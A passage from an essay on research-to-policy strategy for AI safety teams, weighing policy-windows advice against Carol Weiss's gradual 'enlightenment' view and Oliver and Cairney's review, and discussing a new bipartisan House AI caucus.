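Most of these methods fit the advice that Rose and colleagues (2020) gave environmental researchers in *Policy windows for the environment*. They recommend foreseeing windows or helping to create them, responding quickly when they open, framing research to suit them, and persevering while they are closed. They add that these four strategies depend on one another. For example, a team that persevered for years could still miss a window if it could not respond within a week.

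The paper supports this advice with examples, mainly from nature conservation. It does not compare researchers who followed the advice with similar researchers who did not, so it cannot establish how much the advice helps. Looking only at successful cases would make perseverance seem more effective than it is. In California, Wiener introduced SB 53 only 100 days after the veto, and it became law. Lord Holmes was just as persistent in Britain, where he introduced his AI bill twice, but it is still not law.

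Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how governments use research, would have questioned the focus on windows. In *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977), she argued that a study rarely settles a particular decision. More often, the concepts and findings of research change, over years, which problems officials notice and which solutions seem reasonable. She called this the "enlightenment function" of research. Officials may not remember where an idea came from by the time they act on it.

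*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) reports Weiss's interviews with 155 people in senior positions in American mental health agencies. Many said research influenced their work but struggled to name a study that had affected a specific decision. Many also found it hard to say when they had made a decision. They had written a memo or approved a budget line, and policy had built up from such small steps. If policy develops this way, researchers may have no window to prepare for.

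Weiss also warned that slow influence could bring "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment, because an idea can lose its qualifications as it spreads. The 10^26 threshold, for example, reached three legislatures, while the warnings about using it had much less effect.

For *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (2019), Kathryn Oliver and Paul Cairney searched systematically for published advice to academics and condensed it into eight recommendations. These include doing good research, making it readable, building relationships with policymakers, and being "entrepreneurial" or finding someone who is. They found that most of this advice sounds like common sense but hides disagreement about what problem it is meant to solve. Little of it is backed by evidence that it works, and it could mislead people who are new to policy.

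Their argument matters because following the advice takes a lot of time. A researcher who spends a day a week meeting officials has a fifth less time for research. Access is also unequal, so a well-known professor's account of how to befriend a minister may be useless to a junior researcher. And people who influenced a policy are more likely to write advice than people who did the same things and failed.

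### What a small team would do

An AI safety team with five people and three years of funding could follow Rose and colleagues by having one person track bills and consultations while the others keep a few results ready to update. The team would rewrite its findings whenever a new bill made them relevant, and would keep working after a defeat.

A team that took Weiss's view would spend far less on tracking bills. It would work on questions likely to matter for a decade, such as what counts as losing control of an AI system, and explain them to legislative staff, journalists and students. It would not judge a project by whether someone cited it in the next vote.

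Oliver and Cairney suggest that a research team first ask whether it should seek influence at all, what for, and how doing so might harm its research. A team that did seek influence could often work through organisations that already have access to policymakers. It would also record its failed attempts so that it could learn whether its efforts were making any difference.

The AI cases give Weiss some support. No single study explains why the threshold spread, and incident reporting moved from a federal advisory paper to a state law over about two years. Neither depended on a team being ready in a particular week. Other cases fit her account badly. The Senate's vote on the moratorium was a definite decision at a known hour, and LawAI's analysis of the compromise reached senators' offices the day after the group wrote it. Weiss interviewed people who ran agencies, so her findings probably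 apply better to guidance and regulations than to votes in a legislature. Evidence about AI can also go out of date before it has had time to influence policy gradually.

Some evidence also supports Oliver and Cairney's doubts. Newsom chose the leaders of the California report, OpenAI invited METR, and AISI could write to the prime minister because it is part of the British government. An unknown team could not have got the same access by following tips. But access was not always necessary. Anyone could comment on the draft California report, and the final version was more critical of computing thresholds after public comments and further review. LawAI relied on advocacy groups to pass on its analysis, which is close to what the review would recommend.

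These approaches suit different kinds of finding, so they conflict less than they seem to. A definition of an AI incident can spread slowly, but a test of the newest model has to reach officials quickly. It is harder to decide how much to spend on preparing for an incident. METR's work suggests that a few experienced people can establish important facts within a month, but it is a single case in which the company cooperated.

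### A new caucus in Congress

In November 2026, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could give researchers another way to advise lawmakers quickly. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members and is co-chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, to assess the causes and inform Congress's response.

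The main attraction for a small team is that it can learn in advance whom to contact. It would have an obvious reader in each party for a two-page account of what is known about an incident, with a list of what is still uncertain. The caucus might also want to know which records to request before a company deletes them.

The caucus may have limited influence because it is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the House floor. It has no staff budget, and members have to register it again when the new Congress meets in January. It plans to draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community for its assessments. That list does not include independent researchers, so they would have to introduce themselves before the next incident.
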